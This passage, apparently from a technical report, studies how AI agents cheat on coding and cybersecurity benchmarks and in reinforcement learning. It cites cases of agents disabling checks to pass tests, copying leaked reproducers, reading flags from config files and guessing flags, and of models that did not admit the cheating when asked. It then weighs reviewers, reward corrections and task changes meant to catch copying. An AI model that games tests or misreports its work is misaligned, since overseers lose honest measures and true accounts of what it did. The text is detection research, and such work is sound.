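| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
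| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The first two rows cover solution contamination, the kind of cheating that corresponds to copying a reproducer. They are based on only six successes. On Cybench, CAISI found three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and on SWE-bench Verified it found two, both by o3. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach, much as a model might find a reproducer in a test folder.

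These percentages are lower bounds, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. Human reviewers removed false alarms from the successes the tool flagged, but they couldn't recover cheating it never flagged. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench flags, and none guessed correctly.

More recent models still try to cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried at least once. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%. That can't be compared directly with CAISI's figures, because AISI used different tasks and counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. AISI calls its results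 lower bounds, but it estimated how much cheating its monitor missed by running the monitor on cases people had already identified. A developer of crash tasks could make a similar estimate by instructing an agent to copy stored reproducers in a few hundred rollouts and measuring how many the reviewer flags.

AISI's results are also a reason to judge models more by their actions than by their explanations. When asked, models did not reliably admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either. A reviewer can see a copy command even if the model doesn't mention it, but the model's comments may be the only visible evidence that it recalled an input.

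CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then refining their instructions as people check the results. Reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. For crash tasks, they would need the recorded reproducer and the list of stored files that crash the program. They would also need an example of what not to flag, such as an agent reading a valid sample to learn the format. Without one, they might treat the GraphicsMagick file as a copy.

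### Judging which bug an input uses

A related review checks whether the agent used the intended bug. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an input that triggers a known vulnerability and asked them to turn it into an attack that runs code on the target. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret flag, but it may have reached the flag through a different bug. A judge agent therefore reads the whole attempt and all the files it produced. The judge is supposed to reject attempts that used another vulnerability or reproduced a known public exploit.

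The judge made a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but had only 120 successes accepted, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and had 157 accepted. Experts labelled 58 attempts to test two versions of the judge. The version built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the version built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both judges scored 313 attempts and agreed on 294 of them, and people decided the other 19.

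This is good evidence that a language model can identify which bug an exploit uses, although zero errors in 58 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. It is not evidence that the judge can detect copying, because the experts labelled whether each exploit triggered the intended bug, not whether the agent had taken it from a public source.

Ding and Wu reviewed GLM-5.3's CyberGym submissions in a similar way. They accepted an input automatically if its crash signature matched the reference report, and had a language model trace the cause of the other crashes. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed the before-and-after test, 89 triggered a different bug and 10 lacked enough evidence. Excluding these lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. In one HarfBuzz task, the reference bug was in the handling of a substitution table, but the agent's input triggered an unchecked index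 in the font parser. The input passed because the fixed version happened to repair that bug too.

Such a review would remove many of the unrelated crashes that a before-and-after reward accepts. But a copied reproducer triggers the intended bug, so under Ding and Wu's procedure its signature would normally match at once, and the language model would never review it.

### Correcting the reward during training

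Xiaomi built its review into model training. On most coding tasks, a grader agent examines every group of rollouts that contains both passes and failures. It compares the rollouts and can also inspect the repository and run tests. If it finds evidence that a rollout depended on an outside or leaked answer, it sets that rollout's reward to zero before the algorithm computes the advantages. Xiaomi also used offline audits of rollouts to close leaks in the environments.

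*MiMo-V2.6* reports a share of confirmed hacks below 2%. If that share covers the whole batch, it amounts to up to 500 of the roughly 25,000 rollouts in each step. The true share could be higher, since the figure counts only hacks that the grader confirmed. Xiaomi doesn't describe such a grader for its vulnerability tasks. Grading of all kinds made up 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning cost, or about $330,000.

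Take again the group of 16 rollouts with two copies, one honest success and 13 failures. If the developer catches both copies and sets their rewards to zero, the mean reward falls to 1/16, or 0.0625. The honest success receives 1 − 0.0625 = +0.9375, and each copy receives −0.0625, the same as a failed attempt. The outcome is much worse if the reviewer makes mistakes:

| What the reviewer flags | Honest success | Copies | Total push towards copying |
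|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.8125 | +0.8125 each | +1.625 |
| Both copies | +0.9375 | −0.0625 each | −0.125 |
| One copy | +0.875 | −0.125 and +0.875 | +0.75 |
| Both copies and the honest success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the honest success | −0.125 | +0.875 each | +1.75 |

Catching half the copies therefore still leaves training pushing towards copying. Suppose every copy passes the crash check, the reviewer catches a copy with probability d, and the group's other rollouts succeed at a rate p. A copy then earns 1 − d on average and any other rollout earns p. The group's mean lies between the two, so training favours copying whenever

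1 − d > p

Copying has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt as long as a copy escapes detection more often than an honest attempt succeeds. In the example, p is 1/14, so the reviewer has to catch about 93% of copies to remove that advantage. If the model solves a task honestly only once in a hundred attempts, the reviewer has to catch 99%. Detection therefore has to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where copying was already the greatest risk.

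A developer could penalize confirmed copies more harshly by giving them a reward of −1. In the example, each copy would then receive −0.9375, but each of the 13 failures would receive +0.0625, so training would slightly reinforce failed attempts.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm means an honest success is scored as a failure. On a hard task, that may have been the only success in the group of 16 rollouts, in which case the model learns nothing from any of them.

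False alarms can outnumber correct flags when copying is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 successful submissions are copies, and the reviewer flags 90% of the copies and 2% of the honest submissions. It flags 9 copies and about 20 honest submissions, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

The errors would also affect some attempts more than others. A similarity check wrongly flags mostly short inputs, because the format determines most of their bytes, and a careless log check wrongly flags agents that read test files. Giving these attempts zero reward would discourage the model from building minimal inputs and looking at samples, which are both good practice.

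Xiaomi limits this risk by requiring confirmation, and it keeps the original advantages when the grader's output is unusable. CAISI reduced its false alarms by stating the rules more clearly in the task prompt. A developer could also exclude doubtful rollouts from the update, which wastes them but doesn't push the model in the wrong direction.

### Signs of recall

Checks for recall have to rely on indirect signs, and most of the checks below are proposals that no one appears to have tried on crash rewards.

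An agent that succeeds without reading the relevant code may have copied or recalled its input. The GraphicsMagick agent printed about a hundred lines of the parser, including the faulty length check, before it built its file. If it had submitted the same 17 bytes as its first action, recall would be a much more plausible explanation. A developer could list the functions in the crash's stack trace and in the fix, then flag successes in which the agent opened none of them.

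An agent that finds a crashing input without opening the relevant source file has not necessarily copied or recalled that input. With the compiled harness, it can mutate a sample until the program crashes, without reading any code. The model may also remember the project's public source code without remembering the reproducer. If the developer withheld rewards whenever the file was unopened, training would teach the model to open it before submitting a remembered input. This sign is therefore better used to choose transcripts for review than to set rewards.

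Comparing rollouts with each other may be more informative. Even though they start from the same files, sixteen attempts at the same task will rarely produce the same 500 bytes without copying or recalling them. If several rollouts submit an identical long file, and the logs rule out a common source in the environment, the model has probably memorized it. The developer doesn't need a copy of the memorized file, so this check could reveal a reproducer that nobody had collected. It works poorly for very short or repetitive inputs, which rollouts can easily produce independently.

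### Withholding information

A developer can also rerun the model without the material needed to work out the crashing input. If the model still produces that input, it either memorized it or guessed.

CyberGym's level 0, which withholds the description of the bug but still gives the agent the source code, offers a weak version of this test. GPT-4.1 triggered the target bug in 3.5% of all tasks at this level and in 5 of the 142 tasks (also 3.5%) whose bugs were disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. The matching rates give no sign that it was recalling the older bugs, but five successes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

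A stricter test is to withhold the source code and give the model only the name of the project, the harness and the description. A crash would then be a warning that the model may have memorized the input for that task. The closest published practice is the filter in *CyberFactory*, which dropped CVE tasks that existing models could solve by generating the input directly. A developer could run the test on each task before training and again at intervals, since reinforcement learning may lead the model to recall memorized material that it did not produce earlier.

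A model that can't produce a reproducer without the source code might still recall it after reading the surrounding files, because context can help it remember. Shen and colleagues measured how often models wrote patches very similar to the developers' own fixes. When the models saw only the vulnerable code and its surroundings, an average of 11% of patches passed the similarity threshold. When they worked as agents with the whole repository, the crash report and the reproducer, 25% did. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models recall the fixes. It may also have helped them work out the correct fix, which for a missing bounds check is often nearly identical to the developers' version.

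### Altering the task

Changing the task can also stop memorized answers from working. In *PatchBench*, the most thorough experiment of this kind on vulnerabilities, Shen and colleagues reintroduced old bugs from ARVO by reversing each original fix in the newest version of the project where this still worked. They then rewrote the surrounding code by renaming variables, restructuring loops, swapping blocks and operands, and adding confusing but harmless code. The developers' original patches no longer fit the changed code, and the share of agent patches that looked memorized fell to nearly zero.

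Part of that fall was inevitable, because a patch for rewritten code has to look different from the original. The success rates are more informative. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original reproducer on 97.3% of the unaltered tasks in SEC-bench and on 97.2% of the altered ones. If memorized patches had produced many of the successes on the unaltered tasks, the rate should have dropped on the altered ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks contain different bugs, and an agent can often stop one crash with a superficial check.

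*Capture the Flags* (2026) applies the idea to security puzzles. It turns single challenges from Cybench and a similar collection, Intercode, into families of variants by rewriting their code without changing what the code does.

Neither method would catch a memorized reproducer. Renaming a variable doesn't change how a program reads its input, so the old file still causes the crash. *PatchBench* depends on this, since it gives agents the original reproducer along with the altered code. A test for recalled inputs has to change the input format instead.

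For GraphicsMagick, a builder could swap two fields so that each block begins with its name and not its length. The altered program would read the old file's length as a name and the letters LOOP as a length of more than a billion bytes, and would presumably reject it. An agent that reads the altered parser can still build a working input. The full test would go as follows:

1. Change how the program reads its input, in both the pre-patch and the post-patch build.
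2. Convert the valid sample files to the new format, so that they don't mislead an honest agent.
3. Convert the recorded reproducer, and confirm that the new version causes the original crash and the old version doesn't.
4. Run the model on the original and the altered task, with enough rollouts to compare success rates.
5. Do the same for bugs disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The last step is necessary because an unfamiliar format makes the task harder even for a model that remembers no reproducers. A model may legitimately know the MNG format and build its file on that basis, and it would fail on the altered program until it noticed the change. If a is the success rate on the original tasks and b the rate on the altered ones, the effect of recall is roughly

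(a_old − b_old) − (a_new − b_new)

Suppose, for example, that the model's success rate falls from 80% to 65% on old bugs and from 75% to 68% on new ones. Recall would then account for about 8 percentage points (15 − 7) of its success on the old bugs.

A model could still remember the old file and convert it. If the builder only scrambles the bytes before they reach the parser, that conversion takes one line of code, so it is better to change the parser itself. Changing the parser takes more work, and Shen and colleagues had to repair some of their much simpler alterations by hand. But one altered parser can be used for every bug in the same format, and some projects supply dozens of tasks.

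The same alteration could be used in training as well as testing. If the builder converts the valid samples but leaves the crashing files in the old format, unedited copies from a test folder and memorized inputs both fail because they use the old format. Neither earns a reward that a reviewer would have to revoke later.
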